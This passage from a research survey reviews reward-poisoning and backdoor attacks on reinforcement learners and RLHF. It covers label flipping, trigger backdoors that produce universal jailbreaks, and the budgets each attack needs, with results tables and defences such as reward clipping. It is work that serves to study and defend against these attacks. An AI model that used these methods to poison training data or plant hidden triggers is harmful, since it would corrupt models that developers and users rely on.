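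In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) considered that attack impractical too. The attacker has to know the learning algorithm, see a whole batch of experience before changing any of it, and use more computing power than the agent.

The attacker in this study doesn't know the learning algorithm or how the environment works, can't store or analyse much past data, and aims only to make the agent perform badly. The experiments covered two attacks on eight standard control tasks, with six learning algorithms. One attack penalises an arbitrary set of actions, so the agent learns to avoid them even where they are the right choice. The other penalises everything except a randomly generated behaviour. Both attacks need to change few rewards, because a competent agent soon stops taking the penalised actions.

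The table gives scores for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, trained with an algorithm called TD3. Without an attack, it scored 3,502.

| Share of rewards the attacker could change | Changes at random times | Penalty for arbitrary actions | Penalty for all but random behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,580 | 3,443 | 3,452 |
| 0.5% | 3,524 | 2,845 | 3,072 |
| 1% | 3,482 | 159 | 963 |
| 2% | 3,021 | 23 | 1,501 |

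Each score is for the best policy the agent reached during training, averaged over ten runs, so a developer couldn't have avoided the loss by going back to an earlier version of the agent.

Other results were less dramatic. The algorithm SAC normally scored 3,496 on the same robot. Each attack lowered its score to about 2,220 by changing 1% of the rewards. Changing 2% lowered it to 55 with the first attack and 2,901 with the second. The attacks largely failed against one algorithm in LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft. Xu and colleagues suggest that this agent may not have learned as efficiently as their theory assumes.

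These attacks change few rewards, but they change each one by a large amount. Across the eight tasks, the changes were roughly three to seven times the range of the average reward per step. In Hopper, each change was 25, while even the best policies average only about 4 per step. Xu and colleagues chose such large values because smaller ones might not affect learning under any attack. In tests on tasks with a fixed list of actions, small changes did have little effect.

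They also tried reversing the sign of rewards, which other researchers had used to test their algorithms' robustness. With the same 1% limit, this lowered the Hopper score only to 3,157 with TD3 and did no harm with SAC. An algorithm that withstands sign flips could therefore still fail badly against a better-chosen attack.

The same group then tried to teach deep agents a particular target policy. In *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Singh (2023) tested targets ranging from random behaviour to expert play in Mountain Car and Half-Cheetah. The attack penalised the agent more the further its action was from the target action. Agents took actions close to the target for most of their training if the penalty was large enough, but sometimes behaved much as they did without an attack if it was too small.

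In some tests, the attacker had to stop once its changes to the rewards reached a total limit. The agents often kept following the target behavior because they rarely retried the actions they had learned to avoid, and so seldom received unaltered rewards for them. Another attack, which also added a bonus for every target action, did worse. It had to change a reward on every step, so it reached the limit early in training, and the unaltered rewards that followed conflicted with what the agent had learned.

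Xu and Singh call their attack black-box because the rule for changing rewards requires no knowledge of the environment. But they produced the skilled target policies by training agents in that environment, and only the random targets needed no such training. A real attacker who wanted competent behaviour with a hidden flaw would need a copy of the environment, or a policy from someone who had one.

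### Deep agents that learn from a log

An attacker can stop an agent that learns by acting from ever discovering good behaviour, but not an agent that learns from a stored log, which may already contain plenty of it. Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024), in *Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried instead to make good behaviour in the log look bad and bad behaviour look good. Their attacker has the whole log but doesn't know the learning algorithm. Before altering the rewards, the attacker trains several agents on the log to find out which behaviours they can learn from it.

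They tested the attack on D4RL, a standard collection of logs from simulated robots. On its scale, a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. In the table, "medium" logs come from a moderately skilled agent, and "replay" logs contain everything such an agent did while learning.

| Log | No attack | 30% of rewards reversed at random | Chosen changes | All rewards reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
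| Half-Cheetah, medium and expert | 91.0 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 13.1 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 105.9 | 99.9 | 82.0 | 16.9 |
| Half-Cheetah, expert | 95.5 | 94.9 | 93.8 | 80.9 |
| Walker, medium | 81.8 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 67.7 |
| Walker, medium replay | 80.2 | 78.7 | 31.9 | −0.2 |
| Hopper, medium replay | 85.2 | 25.1 | 30.3 | 0.7 |

Xu and colleagues describe the attack as usually effective, but it lowered the agents' scores by less than a quarter on four of the six logs. On the Hopper replay log, reversing rewards at random did slightly more damage than the attack. Each score is for the best of the last ten saved versions of the agent, so a developer who kept the final version might have seen a larger drop.

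The contents of the log seem to matter as much as the attack. When the log contained only expert behaviour, reversing every reward still left a score of 80.9, because there was little bad behaviour to copy. Agents trained on the replay logs, which mix good and bad behaviour, lost the most. This agrees with Li and colleagues' earlier finding that cautious offline agents tolerate wrong rewards when their logs contain only good behaviour.

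The attacker also had a large budget, equal to the total change from reversing the sign of 30% of the rewards. Reversing a reward's sign changes it by twice its size, so the budget was about 60% of the sum of the absolute values of all rewards in the log.

Researchers have since attacked more complicated systems. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists attacks on groups of agents and on federated learning, in which many participants train a shared policy. A dishonest participant can exploit the way the system combines everyone's contributions.

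### Backdoors in game and control agents

A backdoor attacker has two aims that can conflict. The agent must reliably take a chosen action when the trigger appears, but its normal performance must not suffer, or the developer may become suspicious.

*SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) describes TrojDRL as one of the first backdoor attacks on deep agents. It targeted agents learning to play Atari games. The attacker put a trigger into some of the images the agent saw during training, then set the reward to 1 if the agent took the attacker's chosen action and −1 if it didn't. A later attack, BadRL, picked the moments when the chosen action would do the most harm. To find them, the attacker had to train a separate network on the victim's task, which a company is unlikely to share.

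These attackers have to alter observations as well as rewards, because the agent can't link an action to a trigger it has never seen. Some versions of both attacks also override the agent's actions, which Rathbun and colleagues argue is unnecessary and makes the attack easier to detect.

They also show that fixed rewards such as 1 and −1 don't work for every task. Suppose the attacker's chosen action makes a car brake on an empty road, and the agent loses later rewards worth 5 as a result. The false rewards for braking and not braking differ by only 2, so the agent does better by ignoring the trigger.

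Larger fixed rewards don't always make the attack succeed. Rathbun and colleagues construct one small task in which, if the discount factor γ is above 0.5, the agent has reason to refuse the attacker's chosen action however large the fixed reward is. In another, the fixed rewards make a slow route more attractive than a fast one, so the agent gets worse at its normal task.

The SleeperNets attack adjusts the false rewards to the situation. The attacker waits until an episode is over and uses the record to estimate how much future reward each state was worth. The false rewards then cancel out the later consequences of the agent's action, so only the bonus for taking the attacker's chosen action matters. If the estimates were exact, the best policy would always take that action when the trigger appeared and would act optimally the rest of the time.

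Rathbun and colleagues tested SleeperNets in six environments, including video games, robot navigation, simulated driving and stock trading. The attack planted the chosen action more reliably than earlier attacks and reduced normal performance less, while altering fewer than 0.05% of training steps. Foley and colleagues, who did not alter rewards, changed between 5% and 25% of the images. The studies used different agents and had different aims, but these figures suggest that control over rewards lets an attacker plant a backdoor with far fewer changes.

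The attacker needs control of the training process to do this. Rathbun and colleagues defend that assumption by citing 5,175 breaches in a 2024 Verizon report. Those breaches show that intruders often get into company systems, but not how often they reach a training run.

### Would clipping expose these attacks?

If a developer knows the range of the honest rewards, the training program can *clip* any reward outside it to the nearest permitted value and log the change. This would completely defeat some of the attacks on deep agents. In Mountain Car, for example, every honest reward is −1, and the 2022 attacks subtracted 2.5 from some of them. Clipping would turn the resulting rewards of −3.5 back into −1, and the developer could see from the log which ones the attacker had changed.

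Honest rewards vary in Hopper, so an attacker could still lower some of them without leaving their usual range. But a penalty of 25 would stand out, and the experiments don't show how much harm smaller penalties could do on that task.

TrojDRL would pass a check for out-of-range rewards, because its false rewards are −1 and 1 and developers commonly clip Atari rewards to that range. To find the false rewards, a developer would have to compare them with the game's own score.

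SleeperNets is a less certain case. Its theory requires the false rewards to cancel the value of all later rewards, which can be many times larger than an ordinary reward. If every honest step earns 1 and γ is 0.99, future rewards are worth up to 100, so some of the false rewards would be close to −99. They would appear in fewer than one step in 2,000, but a developer who looked at the lowest recorded reward would see them at once. The practical version of the attack has a setting that reduces this correction, which could make the rewards less conspicuous but weakens the argument that the attack must succeed. Clipping would interfere with the cancellation in the same way. A backdoor might still form in tasks where the chosen action has only minor consequences, since there would be little to cancel.

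Clipping would probably help least with stored logs. Xu and colleagues repeated their 2024 attack on two of the logs but lowered the cap on each reward change from twice the largest reward to the largest reward. Reducing the largest reward by the full new cap gives 0, which may well be an ordinary value in the log. The attack worked slightly better with the lower cap because the same total budget covered more recorded moves.

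## Shaped rewards

Like attackers, designers add to an agent's rewards, using shaping terms to speed up learning. *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (Laud and DeJong, 2003) explains this speedup in terms of the *reward horizon*, roughly the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. If the horizon is short, the agent can concentrate on a small critical region of the task instead of exploring all of it.

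An agent can learn the wrong behaviour from a poorly designed bonus. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their finding that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20–50 metres around its starting point. It earned the bonus while heading towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest of each circle.

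### A form of shaping that keeps the best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to avoid this. The designer gives every state a number, its *potential* Φ, which might be a rough guess at how promising the state is. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Whatever potentials the designer picks, the task with the extra reward has the same optimal policies as the original.

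The proof takes a few lines. In the original task, the optimal Q-values satisfy

Q*(s, a) = expected value of [R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and both adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the bracket, gives

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = expected value of [R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the same equation for a task with reward R + F, with Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) in place of Q*(s, a). The optimal Q-values of the shaped task are therefore Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Every action in a state shifts by the same amount, so the best action does not change. The agent also can't gain extra reward by going in circles, because it loses a state's potential when it leaves.

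Ng and colleagues also proved, conversely, that any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive number, may make a worse policy look optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. Other shaping terms can still be harmless in a particular task, but this isn't guaranteed in advance.

### What the theorem implies for poisoning

Like Rakhsha and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues point out that the mathematics of poisoning also describes a helpful teacher, in their case one who wants the agent to learn the optimal policy as soon as possible. *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) calls the attack "adversarial reward shaping". The attacker and the teacher differ in the policy they want the agent to learn.

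Together, these results imply that potential-based shaping leaves the safety thresholds for Q-learning unchanged, although this is an inference that neither paper states. The thresholds depend only on the discount factor and the action gaps, and subtracting Φ(s) from every Q-value in a state doesn't change the gaps.

The corridor shows this. Suppose a designer sets the potential to −0.1 for each step that remains, so it is −0.4 at the leftmost square, −0.3 at the next one and 0 at the goal. For the two actions at the leftmost square, the numbers are:

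| | Step right | Step left into the wall | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Shaping term | 0.9 × (−0.3) + 0.4 = 0.13 | 0.9 × (−0.4) + 0.4 = 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Shaped reward | 0.03 | −0.06 | 0.09 |
| Original Q-value | 0.3851 | 0.2466 | 0.1385 |
| Shaped Q-value | 0.7851 | 0.6466 | 0.1385 |

With shaping, the immediate reward for stepping right is 0.09 higher than for bumping into the wall. But the action gap is still 0.1385, so Δ1 stays at 0.0069 and Δ3 at 0.132. Shaping also widens the range of the rewards from 1 to 1.18, so the safety margin Δ1 shrinks slightly relative to that range, from 0.7% to 0.6%.

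A shaping term that isn't potential-based can change the margin. Adding 0.05 for each step towards the goal and subtracting 0.05 for each step away is not potential-based when γ is 0.9. If bumping into the wall earns neither, this term widens the gap at the wall to 0.156 and raises Δ1 to 0.0078. The best policy stays the same in the corridor, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it would elsewhere.

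A reward change of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) cannot alter the optimal policy by itself, however large. If someone set the potential of one square to 100 and left the others at 0, some rewards would change by 100 times the range of the original rewards, yet walking to the goal would still be best. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues' attacks on the corridor succeeded with changes of 0.1. The size of a reward change is therefore a poor guide to the harm it can do unless its pattern is also known.

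This conclusion does not automatically extend to adaptive attacks. In 2012, Devlin and Kudenko proved a version of the theorem for potentials that change during training. But Bahrpeyma (2026) warns in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that if the potential depends on what the agent has learned so far, the result doesn't show that the original task's optimal policies are preserved.

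### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem concerns which policy is optimal, not how quickly the agent finds it. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that a Q-learning agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose Q-table starts with Φ(s) added to each entry for state s. The potential is therefore an initial guess about the value of each state.

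If the potential of each square in the corridor equalled its true value, the best move would earn a shaped reward of 0 and every other move would earn minus its action gap. This would make learning easy, because the agent could pick the best move by looking one step ahead.

A poorly chosen potential can slow learning. Wiewiora notes that if the starting values are too low, an agent may need time exponential in the size of the task to find a goal even once. Because training time is limited, a misleading potential could leave the agent with a poor policy even though the optimal policy hasn't changed.

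Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured how much the choice of potential matters. They trained 10 agents with each kind of reward to cross a 9 by 9 grid through a single gap in a line of lava. Each agent could see only a 7 by 7 area around it.

| Term added to the goal reward | Final success rate | Agents that never learned | Early episodes that ended in lava |
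|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 1 | 22.5% |
| Potential based on straight-line distance | 61% | 3 | 53.3% |
| Potential based on shortest safe path | 93% | 0 | 28.9% |
| Bonus for getting closer, no penalty for retreating | 0% | 10 | 7.7% |

The shortest-path potential led the agents to the gap, while the straight-line potential didn't account for the lava and gave no clear benefit. The simple bonus wasn't potential-based, so an agent could keep collecting it by stepping back and forth between two squares, earning about as much as it would by reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus on two tasks learned to reach the goal.

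Even the better potential sometimes failed. On an easier task with a wall instead of lava and a 5 by 5 view, 3 of the 10 agents with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned, while all 10 agents trained without shaping succeeded. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested one explanation, that the shaping term slightly rewarded agents for standing still, but reversing that reward didn't solve the problem.

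The lava deaths occur because the potential must be zero in every state that ends an episode to preserve the optimal policy. The potentials in this study rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, and they also had to be 0 in the lava because it ends the episode. Halfway along the route, stepping into lava earned a shaping reward of about 0.5 under the straight-line potential, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. The total shaping reward over an episode is the same either way, so dying is never the best policy, but the large immediate reward misleads an inexperienced agent.

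Ignoring the rule is worse. Suppose the designer of the corridor gives every square a potential of −3, including the goal. The shaping term then adds 0.3 to every reward, so the agent does best by avoiding the goal, as in the earlier example of a constant bonus. If the designer changes only the goal's potential to 0, the reward for the final step is 3.9 and the original policy is best again.

Time limits cause a similar problem. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) shows that if an episode stops after H steps, a term of γ^H × Φ(s_H) remains, which depends on the agent's final state. With γ at 0.99, this term is about 4% of the final state's potential after 324 steps, but 82% after 20 steps. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) leaves non-zero potentials at the ends of episodes, giving up the guarantee for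 a stronger effect on learning speed.

The theorem still holds when agents use neural networks, because it describes the task itself, but it doesn't show that a network will find the optimal policy. In a task that never ends, adding a constant to every potential should not change which policy is best. According to Bahrpeyma, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that adding a constant measurably affects how well deep agents learn.

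### Sparse and dense rewards

A *sparse* reward arrives only at a few events, such as reaching a goal, while a *dense* reward gives feedback at nearly every step. No published study appears to test both against the same poisoning attack. The closest studies measure other kinds of robustness, and their results are mixed.

Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, trained agents to defend simulated computer networks. One dense reward subtracted 1 for every compromised machine at each step, and another also penalised some defensive actions. The sparse rewards gave +1 only when no machine was compromised, gave −1 only when all of them were, or used both rules. The team trained 25 agents in each setting and judged every agent by the same measure, the number of machines the intruder compromised.

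In one of the two simulators, with networks of 2 to 50 machines, the sparse reward that combined +1 and −1 gave the best average results, followed by the one with only +1. The two dense rewards came next, and the sparse reward with only −1 did worst. Bates and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards work well if they match the goal and the agent encounters them often. Training also fluctuated about ten times as much with dense rewards as with sparse ones. Bates and colleagues measured the fluctuation in units of reward, so part of the difference may reflect the larger totals that dense rewards produce.

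Nobody interfered with the rewards in that study. *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning*, a 2020 robotics paper, comes closer to poisoning because its dense reward contained errors. The paper found that these errors accumulated over the steps and limited how good the final policy could be. Starting with the dense reward and later switching to an accurate sparse one made training less sensitive to the noise. But when the researchers made the robot's estimates less accurate by shifting the camera, agents trained only on the dense reward still outscored those trained only on the sparse one, by about 75 points at a 5-degree shift and 50 points at 10 degrees.

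*SA-VLA* (2026) also favours dense rewards, which made training faster and smoother when a robot explored with added noise, although the noise wasn't in the rewards. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compared agents trained with and without shaping under random "hallucination" attacks, which interfere with what an agent perceives. In two of its test environments, shaping made no significant difference to the average failure rate.

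The theory suggests that a Q-learning agent's safety threshold depends on the action gaps rather than on how dense the reward is. Potential-based shaping can make a sparse reward dense without changing the action gaps, so the threshold stays the same. Other dense terms can narrow the gaps or widen them, as the penalty for each move does in the corridor.

Reward density may matter more for how many rewards an attacker has to change and how visible the changes are. If the agent is rewarded only at the goal, an attacker can do damage by falsifying just those rewards, as in the sign-flipping experiments by Majadas and colleagues. But a false reward anywhere else would stand out, because the true reward there is always zero.

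### Shaping terms that are themselves learned

Designers don't have to write shaping terms by hand. In *Autonomous Shaping*, Konidaris and Barto (2005) had an agent learn to predict intermediate rewards from a series of easier tasks, then used the predictions to speed up learning on related, harder ones. Bahrpeyma describes newer methods that take the shaping term from the agent's value estimates, human feedback or large language models.

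A learned term makes the reward sensitive to data again, even if the basic reward is a hand-written rule. If a model supplies only a fixed potential that is zero wherever an episode ends, the theorem applies however wrong the model is. We can infer that poisoned training data could then slow learning but not change the optimal policy. If the developer adds the model's output directly to the reward, this guarantee no longer holds.

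Researchers have found it hard to keep learned shaping terms in the potential-based form, which preserves the optimal policy. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed converting any advice into a potential by learning a second value function. Behboudian and colleagues later showed that this conversion can alter the optimal policy. Their method reduces the influence of the advice to zero by the end of training.

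Curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, have the same weakness. They are not normally potential-based, and they can draw an agent towards random noise, because it never becomes predictable. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) corrects such bonuses using the agent's own value estimates. In the hard Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the corrected bonus still helped the agent explore, while earlier corrections did no better than leaving the bonus out. But the agent learns those estimates from its rewards, so poisoned rewards could also distort the correction.

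Reusing stored experience can also break the guarantee. Many agents save past moves and learn from them again later, when a learned potential may have changed. If the software updates the potential of the state the agent entered but not of the one it left, the terms no longer cancel along the agent's path. Bahrpeyma raises this concern about a 2026 method by Müller and Kudenko, in which a model that interprets images and text helps revise the potential during training. Müller and Kudenko say their method preserves the optimal policy, but Bahrpeyma could not confirm this from the published description.

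## Rewards learned from human preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the agent's whole reward, not just a learned shaping term, comes from a model fitted to people's preferences. An attacker can therefore corrupt the reward by submitting false preferences.

### From choices to scores

Developers turn annotators' choices between two answers into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If a reward model gives answers A and B the scores R(A) and R(B), it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

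P = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

When the two answers have equal scores, P is 50%. A lead of 1 for answer A raises it to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log P over all of them. Adding 10 to every score would not change any probability, so the model's sensitivity to its data is best measured on the differences between scores.

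Suppose ten annotators compare the same two answers, A and B, and eight prefer A. The best-fitting reward for A is then higher than the reward for B by ln(8/2), or 1.39. If an attacker reverses one of the eight labels, this lead falls to ln(7/3), or 0.85. Reversing four puts B ahead by 0.41. If 1,000 annotators had split in the same proportions, one reversed label would move the lead by only 0.006.

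Real datasets rarely compare the same pair of answers many times, but a false label also changes the scores of other answers with the same features. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, for example, only ten might involve answers that differ in whether they mention a certain brand. If the annotator preferred the answer without the brand in eight of those ten, a simple model with one weight for the brand would set it at −1.39. Reversing four of those eight labels changes the weight to +0.41, so the model now raises the score of every answer that mentions the brand. The attacker has altered only 0.04% of the dataset, but that includes 40% of the comparisons that determine the brand's weight.

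False labels also have the most influence where the model is most confident. If A leads by 2, the model gives A a probability P of 0.88 of being preferred. An honest label for A then raises the lead in proportion to 1 − P, or 0.12, while a reversed label lowers it in proportion to P, or 0.88, so one reversed label cancels about seven honest ones. Reversing a label always changes the push by exactly 1, whatever the current lead. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* proves a general version of this for reward models that are weighted sums of fixed features. In these models, reversing a label shifts the training gradient by an amount that depends on the two answers but not on the current weights. An attacker could therefore calculate the effect in advance, without observing the training.

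### Reversed labels in four kinds of task

*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests how many labels an attacker must reverse to corrupt a reward model. The attacker can't edit the answers, and wants the model to rank one target outcome above others. The researchers made this difficult by targeting the outcome that a model trained on unaltered labels scored lowest.

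| Task | Labels reversed | Share of rivals the target matched or beat |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness of chatbot answers | 0.3% | 100% |
| Product reviews | 1% | 60–70% |
| Product reviews | 5% | 100% |
| Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot | 5% | over 60% |
| Hopper | 10% | about 90% |
| Reacher and Walker, two other simulated robots | 10% | just over 50% |
| Atari games | 5% | nearly 50% |

The chatbot dataset has 30,000 comparisons, so 0.3% is about 90 labels. Wu and colleagues attribute the result to repetition, since the dataset has relatively few prompts and answers and many comparisons involve the same ones. They ran this experiment, which used the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, only once because of its cost. They ran the other experiments five times.

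In most experiments the attacker could see the whole dataset. In the robot and Atari tasks, the attacks weakened only slowly as the team hid more of it. On the robot tasks, the attacker did about as well without knowing the reward model's architecture.

The attacks had little effect on the models' overall accuracy, so a developer who checked only that figure would probably miss them. Wu and colleagues say that even a drop of more than 10% might not look suspicious, because annotators often disagree.

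For the robot tasks, the unpoisoned labels came from comparing the rewards that the simulator's programmed reward function gave to short recordings of movement. When a model trained on these comparisons replaces that function, an attacker who controls a tenth of the labels can make the model favour one of the worst recordings in the Hopper task.

The attack's success also depended on the type of reward model. On the product reviews, a neural network and a simple linear model predicted unaltered preferences about equally well, with test accuracies of 92.3% and 91.5%. But to succeed completely, the attacker had to reverse 10% of the labels against the linear model and only 5% against the network. When trained on unaltered labels, the network fitted them perfectly, while the linear model got about 8% of them wrong. The network's greater flexibility presumably let it fit the reversed labels too.

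### From the reward model to the policy

A corrupted reward model does harm only if it changes the policy. RLHF trains the policy to maximize its score from the reward model minus a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model. Under the optimal policy, the odds between two answers equal the starting model's odds multiplied by e^(d/β), where d is the difference between their scores.

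In the brand example, suppose the starting model mentions the brand in 1% of its answers. The table shows how often the best policy would mention it.

| Labels | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest (d = −1.39) | 0.25% | about 1 in 100 million |
| Four reversed (d = 0.41) | 1.5% | 37% |

The same four labels barely change the policy when the penalty is strong, but change it greatly when the penalty is weak. With no penalty, the policy would always pick the higher-scoring answer, so the four labels would make it switch from never mentioning the brand to always mentioning it.

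Wu and colleagues found that most of the damage to their chatbot reward model reached the policy. They trained a policy with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm most often used in RLHF, and chose a target answer at random. With no labels reversed, the policy gave this answer less than 1% of the time. This rose to 93% with 1% of labels reversed, and 99% with 5% reversed. This is strong evidence that reversed labels can control a policy's answer to a particular prompt, but it doesn't show that reversing the same number would change the policy's behaviour across many prompts.

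The evidence on broader behaviour is weaker. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) describes a hypothetical training service that, when a customer uploads preference data to make a model less hateful, secretly reverses the labels on comparisons involving hate speech. Customers with other goals get honest results, so the service looks trustworthy.

They used 6,192 comparisons, a quarter of which contained hate speech according to an automatic classifier. Reversing all the labels on those comparisons lowered one reward model's accuracy from 65.7% to 59.1% and another's from 66.7% to 63.4%. They then used the corrupted reward models to train three versions of GPT-2, with 117 to 762 million parameters. Reversing only a quarter of the targeted labels, about 6% of the dataset, noticeably changed the scores of the policies' answers. Policies trained on fully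 reversed labels tended to score lower, although the largest model didn't follow the same pattern as the others.

The scores came from the honestly trained reward model, which agreed with human choices only about two-thirds of the time, compared with half for random guessing. No humans rated the answers. Entezami and Naseh also note that their models are small and that they did little tuning, so the experiment shows that damage can pass from labels to policy but gives little evidence of how much would pass in a modern model.

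### Longer answers, user votes and images

Some attackers may want a change that looks harmless. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHFPoison*, considered a dishonest annotator who wants a model to write longer answers, which cost more to produce. Their attack, RankPoison, lengthened the answers without reducing the model's safety.

In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) later ran RankPoison on newer models, reversing 5% of the labels and training with DPO. The table shows how much longer, on average, the poisoned models' answers were than those of a model trained on unaltered labels.

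| Model | PKU-SafeRLHF, 73,907 comparisons | HH-RLHF, 160,800 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 44% | 55% |
| Llama 2 7B | 29% | 108% |
| Llama 2 13B | 25% | 163% |

The largest model changed least on one dataset and most on the other. The same share of false labels can therefore have very different effects depending on the data, and model size alone doesn't predict how much those labels will change a model.

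These attackers had access to the preference dataset. Entezami and Naseh describe a 2024 study, *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*, in which the attackers are ordinary chatbot users. They can't see the dataset, but the company collects preference data from its users' conversations, so what they type can influence the reward model. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), the attacker could only send prompts and vote on the answers. A single user could plant false facts and insecure coding habits this way in a model that developers later trained on the votes.

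An attacker can corrupt a reward model without falsifying any labels. *BadReward*, a 2025 paper on text-to-image models, describes an attack that alters some of the images annotators compare, so the reward model learns the wrong preferences from correct labels. Checking the annotators' work would not reveal this attack.

### Backdoors in preference data

In Rando and Tramèr's *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), the attacker adds a trigger to some of the prompts in the preference data and reverses the labels for those prompts. After RLHF, the model gives harmful answers on any topic when a user includes the trigger.

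Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) report in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* that this attack needed to poison between 3% and 5% of the data. They tested similar backdoors on three models of about 7 billion parameters, trained with DPO on 42,537 comparisons. In one version, the attacker alters comparisons chosen at random. In the other, the attacker trains a copy of the victim model on unpoisoned data and uses it to find the most influential comparisons to alter. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. The ratings below are for Llama 2 7B after five passes through the data.

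| Share of data altered | Chosen at random | Chosen with a copy of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Altering 0.5% of the data, or about 212 carefully selected comparisons, did as much harm as altering 4% at random. But the result depends on long training. After two passes, the rating at 0.5% was only 2.09, hardly different from the 1.99 for random selection.

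The attacker also needs to know which model the victim will train. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their most influential comparisons, but Llama 2 shared almost none with either. Someone who poisons a public dataset without knowing which model will be trained on it would lose much of this advantage.

Making a model harmful all the time, without a trigger, took far more data, probably because honest comparisons contradict the false ones on ordinary prompts, whereas no honest comparison contains the trigger. On Mistral, reversing a carefully selected 25% of the labels had about the same effect as reversing 50% at random. The small amount of poisoned data needed for a backdoor is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much is needed to corrupt a model's general behaviour.

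*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) compared many models under the same attacks. The attacker can edit prompts and answers as well as labels. In four of the eight scenarios, the attacker alters 3% of the data, and the trigger is meant to make a model mention a particular company, politician or political issue. In the other four, the attacker alters 5%, and the trigger is meant to make answers less helpful, truthful, honest or obedient to instructions.

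The final version of *PoisonBench* covers 22 models and finds that larger ones aren't always more resistant. The earlier version, with 21 models, gives detailed results. The figures below are the average increase, in percentage points, in how often a model mentioned the attacker's chosen subject when the trigger was present.

| Model family | Results by number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B: 8; 3B: 16; 7B: 31; 14B: 78 |
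| Llama 2 | 7B: 67; 13B: 12 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6B: 2.3; 9B: 0.7 |

Results also varied within a single model. The attack raised the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B mentioned a politician by 47 points, but the rate for a political issue rose by less than 1 point. Without the trigger, most of the models behaved almost exactly as they would have after training on unpoisoned data.

The attacks on answer quality lowered helpfulness by 21 to 58 points on a 100-point scale, but honesty by at most 12. These scores come from another reward model, so they may partly reflect how well that model measures each quality.

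Fu and colleagues also varied the share of altered data from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a formula in which the logarithm of the mention rate rises linearly with that share. For Llama 3 8B and one of the companies, the formula implies a mention rate of about 0.25% when the attacker alters 1% of the data, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. This suggests that small shares would do very little to some models, although Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can change a model substantially. The formula isn't reliable for every model, however. For Qwen1.5 14B, it gives a rate of about 6% when the attacker alters 3% of the data, while the main experiment found an increase of 65 points.

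### How many labels an attacker needs

Experiments can show that an attack works with a certain number of labels, but not that it would fail with fewer. Three theoretical papers look for such limits, using models much simpler than a modern chatbot.

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who adds new comparisons to a dataset. The reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, and the policy's log-odds between two answers are also a weighted sum. The attacker knows everything about the environment and can produce a pair of answers with any difference in features. The paper measures the attacker's effort by the number of comparisons added.

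In the simplest case, the dataset is empty and the attacker adds n identical comparisons. Training includes a penalty of strength λ that pulls the reward weights w towards zero. This pull balances the data when

λ‖w‖² = n × x / (1 + e^x)

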